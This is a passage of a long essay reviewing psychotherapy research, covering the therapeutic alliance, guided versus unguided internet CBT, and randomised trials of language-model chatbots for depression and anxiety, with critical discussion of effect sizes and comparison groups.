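Suppose Maria usually rates the alliance 6 out of 7 and has mild symptoms, while Tom usually rates it 4 and has severe ones. Comparing them shows that a stronger alliance goes with milder symptoms, but Maria and Tom also differ in many other ways. A more informative test is whether Tom feels better than usual in the week after a session he rated above his own average. His upbringing, marriage and general level of trust can't explain a difference between one of his weeks and another.

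Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues (2020), in *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms*, did this with data from 17 studies and 5,350 patients, covering the first seven sessions. Patients typically rated their symptoms just before each session and the alliance just after it. The researchers expressed every score as a distance from that patient's own average, in units of that patient's own standard deviation, and fitted the same model to each dataset:

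symptoms at next session = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × alliance now + *β*₂ × symptoms now + error

Because the model includes current symptoms, *β*₁ reflects what the alliance predicts beyond how the patient already felt. The estimate was −0.065 (95% interval −0.092 to −0.038), so a better-than-usual alliance preceded lower-than-usual symptoms. A similar model using symptoms to predict the alliance gave −0.148 (−0.215 to −0.081), so patients who felt worse than usual before a session rated the alliance lower after it.

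The estimated effect of symptoms on the alliance is twice that of the alliance on symptoms, but the two figures aren't comparable. The measurements were about 50 minutes apart in one direction and about a week apart in the other.

The effect of the alliance is small. If Tom's weekly depression scores vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, a session with an alliance rating one standard deviation above his average predicts a depression score 0.2 points lower the next week. Flückiger and colleagues describe an upward spiral, in which a better alliance reduces symptoms and fewer symptoms improve the alliance. Their coefficients imply that this spiral would be weak. Unusual alliance ratings and symptom scores barely carried over to the next session (coefficients of 0.044 and 0.082), so the predicted benefit of one good session falls from 0.065 standard deviations after a week to about 0.01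 after two. The method gives conservative estimates of carry-over, so the real spiral may be somewhat stronger.

These studies could also understate the relationship's importance. They subtract each patient's average, which removes any effect of a steadily good relationship and leaves only the variation around that average. Small fluctuations in a decent alliance are little evidence of what would happen to a patient who had none.

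They also rule out only the third variables that stay constant. Say Tom's therapist takes him through an exposure exercise and it goes well. He rates their agreement on tasks highly that evening and is less anxious the following week. The alliance rating would predict the improvement even though the exercise caused it. The link between alliance and improvement was also weaker in patients with more severe symptoms, who have the most to gain.

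### Comparing therapists, and the trouble with empathy

If some therapists build good alliances with nearly everyone and their patients do better, then how trusting each patient is can't fully explain the link between alliance and improvement. *Psychotherapy Works*, a review that Wampold co-wrote, reports that therapists whose alliances are better on average get somewhat better results. *Examining Therapist Effects in the Alliance–Outcome Relationship* (Del Re, Flückiger and colleagues, 2021) describes the recent findings as somewhat mixed.

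By contrast, *A dyadic approach of assessing the therapeutic alliance in youth mental health* found that young people in mental health and addiction treatment were no more likely to do well if their therapist generally received high alliance ratings from clients. Only the part of the rating specific to each client predicted their outcome, and that part reflects both a real match between client and therapist and the client's general tendency to give high ratings. When a client reported an unusually strong alliance, the therapist was not reliably more likely to report one too (*r* = 0.14).

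Therapists who build strong alliances might also explain exposure well or notice when a patient has stopped doing the homework, so even clearly better results would not show that the alliance itself caused the improvement.

The evidence for empathy has the same weaknesses, and it isn't independent of the evidence for alliance. *Therapeutic alliance, empathy, and genuineness in individual adult psychotherapy* (2018) pooled 53 studies and found that patients who saw their therapist as more empathic and genuine also tended to rate the alliance higher. The separate effects in Wampold's table therefore can't be added up, because a patient who likes the therapist will tend to rate all three highly.

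### What would count as a cause?

Cuijpers and colleagues set out what researchers would need to show before calling something a cause of recovery in therapy:

- it changes before the symptoms do
- more of it brings more improvement
- no third variable drives both
- changing it in an experiment changes the outcome
- a sound theory explains how it works

They accept that the session-by-session studies are better at establishing timing, but those studies are still observational, so an unmeasured variable could affect both the alliance and the symptoms. They conclude that no factor, common or specific, yet meets all the conditions. They also call an American Psychological Association task force "overly optimistic" for declaring empathy and the alliance demonstrably effective.

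In their 2018 synthesis, Flückiger, Wampold and their colleagues reply that the experiment these critics want is impossible. They argue that assigning patients to a poor alliance would be unethical, and that researchers can't administer an alliance because it emerges between two people. They therefore rely on indirect evidence. The correlation holds up across therapies, countries and statistical adjustments, and changes in alliance precede changes in symptoms. On this basis they call the alliance a moderate causal factor, while conceding that the evidence falls short of experimental proof.

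Cuijpers's group thinks an experiment to test whether the alliance causes improvement would be difficult but possible. Following an idea from Zilcha-Mano, therapists in one group could keep the alliance steady while those in the other worked actively to strengthen it, so that no patient would get a bad therapist.

The correlation of 0.28 between alliance and outcome is small enough for ordinary differences between patients to produce much of it. Someone on Wampold's side might reply that we accept that smoking causes lung cancer, although no one ever randomised people to smoke. But smokers get lung cancer many times as often as non-smokers, so any hidden cause would have to be enormous to explain the difference. The most plausible reading is that the alliance contributes something, and that its true effect is well below the 0.57 in Wampold's table.

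### Taking the helper away

Trials of internet CBT come closest to the missing experiment. Everyone gets the same online lessons and exercises, and researchers randomly assign some participants a guide, who typically reads the completed exercises and writes back about once a week. This experimentally varies the presence of a person, which is not quite the same as varying the alliance.

Karyotaki, Efthimiou and colleagues (2021), in *Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression*, obtained individual patient records from 39 trials with 9,751 participants. They counted a programme as guided if someone gave support with its therapeutic content, and as unguided if people got only automated or technical help. Few guides were experienced therapists. The guides were psychology students in 14 trials, trained lay helpers in six, and licensed professionals in five.

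People with a guide finished treatment 0.8 points lower on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire than people without one (95% interval 0.2 to 1.4). Scores after treatment had a standard deviation of 5 to 6 points, so the effect was about 0.15 standard deviations, smaller than the 0.24 needed to matter to patients. Karyotaki's team found no evidence of a difference at six or twelve months.

Guidance made little difference to people who began with mild symptoms (scores of 5 to 9), but people who began above 9 did better with a guide. The results of the large app trials may therefore not apply to people with more severe depression, since most participants had mild depression.

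The benefit of guidance also seems to depend on the disorder. For eating disorders, *Self‐Guided Psychological Interventions for the Treatment and Prevention of Eating Disorders* pooled 12 direct comparisons and found an advantage for guidance of 0.26 (0.13 to 0.39), with no sign that it varied between trials. The contrast is sharpest for panic disorder, where *CBT treatment delivery formats for panic disorder* found that guided self-help worked about as well as individual CBT with a therapist, but unguided self-help was no better than usual care. Most of what the therapist adds in panic disorder may therefore come from a small amount of regular contact. One possible reason is that the exercises are frightening, and a person who must bring on a racing heart alone at home has a strong motive to skip them.

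Two recent trials tested guidance outside CBT, in programmes from the psychodynamic tradition that teach people to notice and express feelings they usually avoid. *Guided versus unguided internet-administered emotional awareness and expression therapy (I-EAET)* (Maroti, 2026) randomised 154 adults with persistent physical symptoms to ten weekly modules, with or without written feedback from a therapist. Symptoms fell in both groups. The guided group did better by an effect size of 0.21, which was not statistically significant, and the gap had narrowed ten weeks later. More of the guided participants reached the threshold for a meaningful response (47% against 30%), but a small shift in the average can move many people over a threshold. The trial was too small to settle whether guidance helps, because detecting a difference of 0.21 takes about 360 people per arm and it had fewer than 80.

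The other trial, published in 2024, assigned 181 adults with social anxiety disorder to guided treatment, unguided treatment or a waiting list for eight weeks. Compared with the waiting list, the effect size was 1.07 for guided treatment and 0.61 for unguided treatment, and the direct difference of 0.46 between the two treatments was significant. A year later that difference had disappeared, because the guided group had kept its gains while the unguided group had improved by more than 9 further points on a 144-point scale. There was no longer a waiting-list group to compare with, so some of this later improvement may have been natural recovery. Still, for social anxiety at least, guidance seems to have sped up improvement more than it increased the total improvement.

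### Someone who will notice

In 2011 David Mohr, Pim Cuijpers and Kenneth Lehman proposed that a few written messages can help through what they called supportive accountability. A person and a coach agree on something definite, such as finishing one lesson by Friday. The person is more likely to do it because they know the coach will see whether it happened and may ask about it. This works only if they regard the coach as trustworthy, well-meaning and competent, since checks from anyone else feel like nagging. People who want to do the exercises for their own reasons should need it less.

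In this account, the bond helps only by getting people to do the work. In Wampold's idea of the "real relationship", by contrast, being cared for should help even someone who does no extra exercises. A guide may also help by teaching, for instance by pointing out that someone has left their thoughts out of a thought record.

In internet treatment, agreement on tasks and goals correlates more strongly with outcome than the bond does. *Alliance in internet-based interventions* (2026) pooled 40 samples with 2,864 participants and found an overall correlation between alliance and outcome of 0.21. The correlation was 0.25 for agreement on tasks, 0.19 for agreement on goals and 0.12 for the bond, which therefore accounts for under 2% of the variation in outcome. People also give alliance ratings to programmes with no helper. In the trial behind *Conceptual Invariance, Trajectories, and Outcome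 Associations of Working Alliance*, these ratings consistently predicted outcome in the group whose helpers used video, but not in the unguided group or the group with text support. The participants had only mild distress, but the result hints that an alliance score may mean different things depending on how present the helper is.

Guides keep people working through a program. In the social anxiety trial, guided participants opened an average of 6.8 of the eight modules, while unguided participants opened 5.6. This fits the theory of supportive accountability, but it doesn't show that opening more modules caused the guided participants' greater improvement.

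A more detailed comparison of types of support, covering 141 trials of online CBT for depression with more than 32,000 participants, makes adherence look like an incomplete explanation. Against usual care, individual clinical guidance had an effect of 0.42, brief standard feedback from a coach 0.31, automated messages 0.30, encouragement from a coach without clinical advice about 0.23, and technical help alone 0.15. If accountability were the main benefit, the coaches who only gave encouragement should have done well, because they offered little else. Their participants were the least likely to drop out, yet improved no more than people who received automated messages and clearly less than those who received individual clinical guidance. Most of the other differences could be due to chance, and dropping out here means missing the final questionnaire, not necessarily abandoning the exercises.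 But the pattern suggests that a good part of a guide's value lies in responding to what the person has written.

Some findings are consistent with the idea that being cared for itself helps people improve. In the social anxiety trial, depression scores in the guided group rose again after the therapists stopped writing, as they might if the contact itself had lifted people's mood. Unguided treatment improved anxiety and depression compared with waiting, but not self-compassion or quality of life. *Efficacy of a brief online intervention in reducing excessive worry* reports that the guided and unguided versions both had large effects on anxiety, but only the guided version also improved sleep and depression. These findings are only tentative evidence, because a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other do not prove that the groups differ.

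To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to vary each factor separately. One group could get a coach who checks progress without warmth, a second could get a warm correspondent who never mentions the exercises, and a third could get precise corrections with no personal contact.

### How much survives without a person

The average PHQ-9 scores in Karyotaki's data give a rough idea of the proportions.

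| Group | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided internet CBT | 13.7 | 7.6 | 6.1 |
| Unguided internet CBT | 14.2 | 9.2 | 5.0 |
| Usual care | 15.2 | 9.8 | 5.4 |
| Waiting list | 13.2 | 12.0 | 1.2 |

Scores fell by 4.9 points with a guide and 3.8 without one, beyond the improvement in the waiting groups, so the unguided programmes kept a little over three-quarters of the benefit. Unguided treatment did better than usual care when Karyotaki and colleagues compared the treatments properly. It appears to do worse in the figures here because they are raw averages from different trials. In the social anxiety trial, unguided treatment kept 57% of the guided effect at eight weeks and all of it at a year. In panic disorder, it had no detectable benefit over usual care.

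However, "unguided" treatment usually involved some human contact. Many participants had a diagnostic interview, a referral from their doctor or a call from the research team before they began. In the 104 depression studies with such contact, the level of support afterwards made no significant difference. In the 38 without it, individual clinical guidance beat every other kind of support, by between 0.32 and 0.68. Trials were not randomly assigned to include an interview, and those that did may have recruited different people. But a single conversation at the start may provide some of the benefit of a weekly guide, perhaps by persuading people that the treatment is meant for them and that someone expects them to try it.

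People with mild or moderate depression get most of the average benefit without a continuing relationship with a helper, so the relationship can't be necessary for most of it. This conclusion is weaker for severe depression, where the relationship could account for more of the benefit, and it doesn't hold for panic disorder. It also applies only to people who volunteered for an online programme and were willing to start it. Someone who would open up only to a person they trusted would probably never have enrolled, so the trials can't show what they would lose without that relationship.

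## Do people improve after talking with a language model, and compared with what?

Guides seemed to help in good part because they could respond to what a person wrote, which the unguided programmes in those trials could not do. A language model can also respond, at any hour and without a guide, so it might restore some of the benefit people lose when they work through the lessons alone.

Improvement among a chatbot's users is weak evidence that the chatbot caused it. Malgaroli (2025) followed 305 adults who used a chatbot built for mental health, with questionnaires every two weeks up to week six and again at week ten. A study like this can show whether people will use a chatbot, but without a comparison group it can't separate the chatbot's effect from natural recovery. Researchers have to compare the conversation with something else to find out what it contributed, and the comparison they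 choose determines which ingredients could explain the result.

### Compared with waiting

Therabot is a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College built from example therapist-patient dialogues based mainly on CBT. Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues tested it in 210 American adults with major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 people access and put 104 on a waiting list. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, then remained available without prompts for another four.

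The trial's paper, published in *NEJM AI* in March 2025, gives these average falls in symptom scores. Each condition was measured with its own questionnaire, so the rows for different conditions aren't comparable.

| Symptoms | Week | Therabot | Waiting list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 4 | 6.1 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| Depression | 8 | 7.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Anxiety | 4 | 2.3 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
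| Anxiety | 8 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Weight and shape concerns | 4 | 9.8 | 1.7 | 8.2 |
| Weight and shape concerns | 8 | 10.2 | 3.7 | 6.5 |

All the differences were statistically significant. The paper reports effect sizes of 0.85 to 0.90 for depression, 0.79 to 0.84 for anxiety and 0.63 to 0.82 for eating disorder symptoms. These depend somewhat on how they are calculated. For example, dividing the eight-week difference in depression by the standard deviation of the changes gives about 0.62, which is still a respectable effect.

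Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reported the best-known figure, a 51% average reduction in depression symptoms. Over eight weeks, the Therabot group's average score fell by 7.9 points from about 15.5. People on the waiting list improved by 4.2 points over the same period without Therabot, so only the remaining 3.7 points, or about 24% of the starting score, can be attributed to it. The same correction reduces the 31% fall in anxiety to about 20%.

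A benefit of 3.7 points is close to the 3.8-point benefit over waiting that unguided internet CBT, which involved no conversation, achieved in Karyotaki's data. We can't rank the two treatments from these raw averages, but a benefit of this size isn't evidence that the conversation added anything to the lessons.

The two groups differed in many ways. Therabot's users received CBT techniques, sympathetic replies, daily reminders and a reason to expect improvement. Staff also stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, and corrected inappropriate chatbot responses 13 times. People on the waiting list received none of this, and some may have put off looking for other help because they knew their turn was coming. In Furukawa's app trial, the advantage of each single skill shrank by more than half when the comparison group got weekly questionnaires and encouraging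 emails, and Therabot's advantage might shrink as much.

Nicholas Jacobson, the trial's senior author, told Dartmouth that the improvement was comparable to that of traditional outpatient therapy. He was comparing it with results from other studies, since the trial had no group treated by therapists. Users spent about six hours with Therabot on average. Heinz and colleagues say future trials should include an active control and a comparison with the same amount of in-person therapy.

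### Compared with the same lessons on a page

Limbic Care is an app in which a chatbot built on language models teaches CBT exercises and offers open-ended emotional support. McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, compared it with a digital workbook that covered the same CBT lessons and exercises in fixed text and images. They recruited 540 American adults who had raised anxiety or depression scores and were not in therapy. Participants chose a course on worry, low mood or sleep and worked through it on their own for six weeks.

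| Over six weeks | Chatbot app | Workbook |
|---|---|---|
| Times opened | 9.6 | 3.9 |
| Total minutes of use | 61 | 16 |
| Minutes of use in the last week | 5.2 | 0.5 |
| Fall in depression (PHQ-9) | 2.67 | 2.68 |
| Fall in anxiety (GAD-7, scale of 0 to 21) | 2.46 | 3.13 |

People used the chatbot almost four times as long as the comparison group used the workbook, but they improved no more. The tracking missed any reading on paper, though only a tenth of the workbook group printed the workbook. Anxiety fell more in the workbook group, but that group started about a point higher and the rates of improvement did not differ significantly, so the larger fall doesn't show that workbooks are better.

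This null result is more informative than most. For depression, the 95% interval for the difference in weekly improvement, multiplied by six to cover six weeks, rules out an advantage of more than about one PHQ-9 point for either group. One point is roughly 0.2 standard deviations here, just under the 0.24 that matters to patients. The team included staff of Limbic, which makes the app, so a bias towards the workbook is unlikely. McFadyen and colleagues had planned to test whether the app was worse than the workbook by more than a preset margin, but they tested whether the groups differed instead.

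The extra use didn't help, perhaps because there was too little of it. It came to 45 minutes over six weeks, far less than the six hours that people spent with Therabot. Or people may have spent the extra time on the wrong activities. About 82% of app users sent a message in the free chat and 67% started a CBT exercise, but fewer than a third completed a guided session, in which the chatbot explores a problem and then chooses a suitable exercise.

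Users who did more guided sessions improved more in anxiety, but they had chosen to do those sessions, so they may have been more motivated or already recovering. When the researchers compared them with people who had made real use of the workbook, anxiety and depression improved at similar rates in both groups, and only everyday functioning improved more in the guided-session users. McFadyen and colleagues present these results as ideas for further trials.

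Another possible explanation is that neither the chatbot nor the workbook did much. The average person in the workbook group looked at it for 16 minutes in total, which is very little treatment to explain a fall of 2.7 points. Everyone in the trial also filled in symptom questionnaires every week, and Furukawa's self-check group improved by nearly as much while doing little more than that. McFadyen and colleagues reply that the falls exceeded those usually seen on waiting lists, and that people who used either format for longer improved faster. But the questionnaires could explain why the falls were larger than on waiting lists, and people who feel better may find it easier to keep using the chatbot or workbook.

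Both groups had the same lessons, so this comparison comes much closer to testing conversation itself than a comparison with a waiting list would. But the app also tracked progress, tailored the exercises, offered emotional support and had a more convenient format, and participants knew which version they had. If the app group had improved more, researchers could not have told which of these differences was responsible.

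### Adding feedback and hiding it

*Effect of AI-Based Natural Language Feedback on Engagement and Clinical Outcomes* (Sekizawa and colleagues, 2026) dealt with the last problem by keeping people unaware of which version of the programme they had. The trial assigned 1,187 Japanese adults to a self-guided CBT programme with AI feedback, the same programme without it, or a waiting list. The programme had six weekly video lessons, each with an exercise in which people wrote down an upsetting situation and questioned their thoughts about it.

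In the AI version, an animated character responded with sympathy to what people wrote, and the software advised them when an entry was unclear or in the wrong place. In the other version, the character had a neutral face and said things like "Uh-huh". The researchers told both groups only that their programme used the latest technology, so expectations should have been about equal.

The AI was an older system, not a language model. It processed people's entries using 28,718 records from earlier users and could not hold an open-ended conversation. The trial therefore tests whether feedback that fits a person's entries helps, and a modern model might give much better feedback.

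| Average PHQ-9 score | Before | Week 7 | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme with AI feedback | 8.8 | 7.9 | 7.4 |
| Programme without it | 8.7 | 7.8 | 7.2 |
| Waiting list | 8.8 | 8.3 | 7.9 |

No difference between the groups was significant, and the averages were slightly better without the AI feedback. But the feedback kept more people doing the exercises. In each group, about half of the participants did an exercise in the first week. By week six, this had fallen to around 30% without feedback and a little over 40% with it.

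The trial gives less evidence against feedback than its size suggests. Half of the participants did no exercise even in week one, and the programme did not do significantly better than the waiting list, so there was little benefit for feedback to increase. When setting the sample size, So and colleagues assumed an effect of 0.10. By the rule given earlier for component studies, a trial needs about 1,600 people per group to detect an effect that small, and this one had just under 400. Many participants also started with mild symptoms, which left little room for improvement.

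So and colleagues also examined which part of the feedback kept people going. People who received a sympathetic response in week one had ten times the odds of continuing, while the association with advice was weaker and not statistically significant. This evidence is too weak to support their conclusion that empathy was a key mechanism, because people received a response only if they did an exercise and wrote something the software could react to, so those who received one were already taking part. If sympathy really multiplied the odds by ten, the randomised groups should have differed by far more than about ten percentage points.

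Another exploratory analysis covered only people who had at least mild symptoms and completed three or more sessions. At week seven, only the programme without AI beat the waiting list. Three months later, fewer people in the AI group than on the waiting list scored above the usual cutoff for depression, while the programme without AI showed no significant difference from the waiting list. So and colleagues suggest that the effects of empathy may appear slowly but last longer. Chance is at least as good an explanation, because the researchers made several comparisons without correcting for their number. The analysis also dropped people who quit treatment but kept everyone on the waiting list who had symptoms.

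In both trials, responsive software got people to do more but did not make them feel measurably better. This fits poorly with the theory of supportive accountability, in which a coach helps by keeping people at their exercises. The theory could still be right if the extra activity was too small to matter or was the wrong kind. Either way, time spent with a chatbot is a poor substitute for measuring symptoms.

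### Compared with another chatbot

Older chatbots are mostly scripted, meaning that people write the responses in advance and rules or menus determine which one appears. A trial that compares a language model with a scripted chatbot can give both groups the same exercises, reminders and chat window. Any difference in improvement between the groups would then come from what the language model adds, chiefly responses written to fit what each person says.

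*Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) reports on the November 2026 review of trials in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*. The review found that generative systems kept people more engaged than rule-based ones and showed more empathy, but had no advantage in alliance over other conversational programs. The trials don't establish the further claim by Yesil, a physician who writes about medical AI, that simpler rule-based platforms achieve equivalent results. Failing to find a difference in symptoms doesn't show that the two are equivalent, especially when most of the trials are weak.

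There is little direct evidence for older programs. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* (2026), a meta-analysis of trials in university students, found two comparisons between chatbots. Both tested MYLO, a program that asks questions to help people think a problem through, against ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns people's statements back into questions. MYLO did slightly worse on depression, by 0.17, but the interval ran from a benefit of 0.58 to a disadvantage of 0.91, which is too wide to show whether the two programs differ.

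ELIZA is still an interesting control because its users have to put their problem into words, even though it teaches no technique and doesn't understand the problem. Putting distress into words may help whatever the response, and a comparison with a waiting list can't separate that effect from the effect of a good answer. The Japanese trial separated them because people in both groups wrote down the same things, but only one group received a fitting response.

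In a meta-analysis of 14 studies of generative chatbots, Zhang (2025) found that chatbots that mainly offered social interaction did better than those that helped with specific tasks. This is consistent with the relationship pathway, but the comparison is between studies, and researchers did not randomly assign people to a social or a task-focused chatbot. The two sets of studies may also have differed in their participants or control groups. Social chatbots could also do better because people use them more.

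### A year with a health chatbot

Most trials end within weeks, but a nationwide American trial published in *JAMA Network Open* in 2026 lasted a year. Researchers gave 400 people either a generative AI chatbot for maternal health or a children's book every month, according to *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026). All were pregnant or had a baby under six months old, and all identified as members of a racial or ethnic minority.

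After 12 months, depression differed by 0.23 PHQ-9 points in the chatbot's favour, with an interval from 1.05 points better to 0.59 worse. Anxiety differed by 0.10 points against the chatbot. Emergency visits, postpartum check-ups, contraception and sleep did not differ significantly either.

The trial is good evidence that giving new and expectant mothers such a chatbot does little, on average, to improve their mood over a year. It is weaker evidence about AI support for people who need treatment. The chatbot covered maternal health in general, and participants were not selected for distress, so many may have had little depression to relieve.

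Giving the comparison group books meant that both groups received something, which removes part of the disappointment of being on a waiting list. But the books did not offer the same information as the chatbot, or any conversation, so a benefit from the chatbot could have come from either. People who used the chatbot more slept longer but were also more anxious. Anxious people may have had more questions, or the answers may have made them worry more, and a correlation can't show which.

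### What the pooled trials show

Early meta-analyses made chatbots look powerful. PsyBot, a chatbot vendor, quotes an estimated effect of 0.70 for reducing psychological distress, from 13 trials with 1,744 participants. *Ai vs human support* (Moen, 2026), on another vendor's site, quotes a 2025 meta-analysis of trials in young people that found an effect of 0.61 on depression but only 0.06 on anxiety. Many of the chatbots in these early trials were not language models, and the control groups varied.

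Later estimates are mostly smaller. Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, pooled ten studies and found an effect of −0.40 on depression, where a negative number means that symptoms fell further with the chatbot. They found no significant effect on anxiety. *The effectiveness of CBT-based NLP-enabled AI conversational agents for mental health intervention* (2026) pooled 15 trials with 1,737 participants and found a small to moderate effect on depression. The effect on anxiety was no longer significant after a correction for unpublished studies.

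The *Journal of Medical Internet Research* review gives the most useful current estimate because it focuses on generative AI and includes 20 randomised trials. Yesil reports an effect on depression of *g* = −0.21 (95% interval −0.41 to −0.02) and a non-significant effect on anxiety of −0.14 (−0.31 to 0.02). The effect on depression amounts to a little over one point on the PHQ-9 and is just short of 0.24, the smallest effect that matters to patients.

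Even that small benefit for depression is uncertain. The usual calculation estimates how much the true effect varies between trials and then treats that estimate as exact. The review recalculated the benefit with the Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman method, which allows for error in the estimate. This matters when trials are few and disagree. The interval widened to between −0.46 and 0.04, so the data are compatible with no benefit or with one about twice the average.

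Fourteen of the 20 trials had a high risk of bias, four raised some concerns and only two had a low risk. Few followed people beyond three months. But bias would not necessarily exaggerate the effect. The review of 15 CBT chatbot trials found larger effects in the better studies and suggests that the literature may understate the benefit. With only 15 trials, that pattern could easily be due to chance.

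The bigger problem is that the average combines trials that answer different questions. Suppose a language model beats waiting by 0.4 but does no better than a workbook. A meta-analysis that gives equal weight to both kinds of trial will report 0.2, which is wrong for both comparisons. The student meta-analysis separated these comparisons and found that chatbots reduced depression by 0.41 and anxiety by 0.44 compared with no treatment or very light support, but had no reliable benefit for either compared with another chatbot. In the review of 20 trials, about 63% of the variation in depression results was beyond what chance would produce, and differences in the comparison groups are an obvious possible cause of part of it.

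Talking with a language model probably helps people with depression somewhat more than doing nothing, through a mixture of technique, attention, the expectation of improving and the effort of describing a problem. There is no good evidence yet that conversing with the model improves symptoms more than doing the same exercises in a simpler form.

The models in these trials are old by the standards of late 2026. Limbic Care's trial ended in July 2024, and the maternal trial began enrolling in October 2023. Newer models may choose exercises better and notice more of what a person leaves out. But Limbic Care's users already found it easier to use, more personal and more motivating than the workbook, so it isn't clear that a more fluent model would have changed the result, though one that helped more people complete the exercises properly might have.

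## How well can a language model deliver specific techniques?

Whether people do an exercise properly depends partly on how well the helper sets it up. Psychotherapy researchers distinguish three things when they assess a helper's work. *Adherence* is whether the helper carries out the steps the therapy prescribes. *Competence*, or quality of performance, is how well they do so, including whether they fit the steps to the patient. *Clinical benefit* is whether the patient gets better. Among human therapists, adherence and competence barely predict benefit (0.04 and 0.14 in Wampold's 2015 table), so a chatbot could score well on both and still help few people.

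### Restructuring one thought

Cognitive restructuring suits a language model because all of it happens in words. Suppose Ellen sends her manager a report, and the manager replies only "Let's talk tomorrow." Ellen can't sleep. A therapist or a model could take her through the steps below, in which she rates her beliefs and feelings from 0 to 100.

| Step | What Ellen writes | Where a model can go wrong |
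|---|---|---|
| Situation and feeling | The manager's message. Anxiety: 80 | It gives tips for the meeting before finding out what she thinks the message means |
| Thought | "She's going to tell me I'm not up to the job." Belief: 85 | It settles for "I'm worried about tomorrow", which makes no claim that she could check |
| Evidence for | The message was curt, and she made a mistake last month | It skips this step or waves the mistake away |
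| Evidence against | The manager writes to everyone like that. Ellen's last review was good | It supplies the list itself, including things it has guessed |
| Alternative | "She probably wants to go through the report. There may be corrections, and I can handle those." Belief: 65 | It offers "You're clearly great at your job", which Ellen doesn't believe and the evidence doesn't show |
| Re-rating | Original thought: 40. Anxiety: 45 | It praises any fall, so Ellen learns which answer to give |

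A printed worksheet can ask for each entry in turn. A conversation adds something when Ellen gets stuck or writes an entry that won't work. CBT therapists then aim for guided discovery, asking questions that lead the patient to the evidence instead of presenting it. Questions are useful here because Ellen has information the model lacks, such as how her manager usually writes. If she works out the alternative herself, she also practises something she can do alone next time.

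The steps don't include a way to choose which thought is worth working on. Ellen's fear about the meeting may rest on an older belief that she is a fraud and everyone will find out, and a therapist who has heard hints of that belief before might work on it instead. The thought may also be true. If Ellen has already had two formal warnings, 85 could be about right, and she needs help preparing for the meeting more than she needs a balanced alternative.

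The fall from 85 to 40 happened within the exercise and is not itself a clinical benefit, since Ellen could reach 40 every evening and still be just as depressed a month later.

### Planning an activity

Behavioural activation depends less on words. The patient notes what they do and how they feel, learns how activity and mood affect each other, chooses activities, schedules them and plans for obstacles. They then have to do the activities themselves.

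Language models can know a therapeutic method at least as well as trainee therapists do. In *Comparing Human and AI Therapists in Behavioral Activation for Depression*, Napiwotzki, Laue and colleagues (2025) gave six language models and eight German psychotherapists in training the same written test in spring 2024. The models averaged 61 points out of 100 on the multiple-choice questions, and the trainees averaged 52. Both groups also responded to ten short case scenarios, and two experts scored the answers without knowing who had written them. Every model outscored every trainee on anticipating what the patient was thinking and feeling. The models kept their lead after the trainees attended a five-hour workshop and studied for five weeks, but the researchers had also given the models the course materials.

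A test like this covers single replies. Iftikhar, Ransom and colleagues (2024), in *Therapy as an NLP Task*, noted that models had already beaten human counsellors at writing a single empathetic response, but researchers knew little about how the models behaved over a whole session.

Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression*, instructed GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to deliver a complete single session in seven phases, from an introduction to a finished activity plan. To avoid testing it on depressed teenagers, they had GPT-4o play the patients too, using case descriptions from therapist training. Ten clinicians, eight of them advanced trainees, rated 48 of these conversations on a 14-item scale made for human therapists. Each item is scored from 0 to 6, and 3 counts as satisfactory.

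The chatbot's average score was 4.03. It did best at assessing mood (5.42) and planning activities (4.98). It did worst at encouraging people to watch how activities affected their mood (3.02) and at explaining positive reinforcement, the idea that people repeat what they find rewarding (2.92). Its main fault was accepting whatever the patient proposed. One patient suggested an evening nap, and the chatbot put it in the plan without asking whether it was a good idea.

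In one of the two worst sessions, the patient kept asking "What if that doesn't help?" In the other, the patient asked for general advice on motivation and stress. The chatbot answered each question and struggled to return to the plan. The researchers checked whether it had completed each phase by looking for markers that the chatbot itself printed. By that measure, it completed all seven phases in every session, even in sessions where the clinicians thought the therapy had broken down.

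The other scores are probably too generous as well, because clinicians rated the artificial patients as very easy to work with (1.23 out of 6 for difficulty). One clinician said that real patients usually begin by saying they can't think of any activities. None of the artificial patients disclosed suicidal thoughts, although some of the case descriptions included them, so the sessions never tested the chatbot's instructions for a crisis.

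### Facing a fear

The man who stopped driving after his panic attacks would begin exposure by listing the journeys he avoids, from easiest to hardest. He picks one and writes down what he expects to happen, perhaps that he will lose control within five minutes of joining the ring road. Then he drives it without the things that usually make him feel safe, such as a passenger or a phone call to his wife. Afterwards he compares what happened with his prediction and repeats the exercise on other roads.

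*The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* (Zaboski, Sugino and King, 2026) explains why the details matter. On the current theory, exposure builds a memory that the situation is safe, which competes with the old fear but doesn't erase it. The patient forms this memory when the outcome differs from what he predicted. If something settles the man's doubt before he reaches the ring road, he learns much less. If he phones his wife on the way, he may conclude that the call kept him safe.

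A language model can help with the list, the prediction and the review. A therapist in the passenger seat could see whether he took the side road or gripped the wheel the whole way, but a model would have to rely on his account, and people who avoid things don't always realize they are doing it. He could also consult the model on his phone just when he is supposed to manage without help, so sometimes the best response is not to reply.

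### Scores on a therapist's scale

In *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models* (2026), Arthur Bran Herbener and his colleagues at Aarhus University tested a chatbot by giving 65 young adults with mild to moderate distress one live CBT session each. Dolan (2026), in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*, reports that the participants were students with problems such as worry, perfectionism or nerves about presentations. The sessions lasted 30 minutes, and a second model tracked the time and signaled when the chatbot should move to the next phase.

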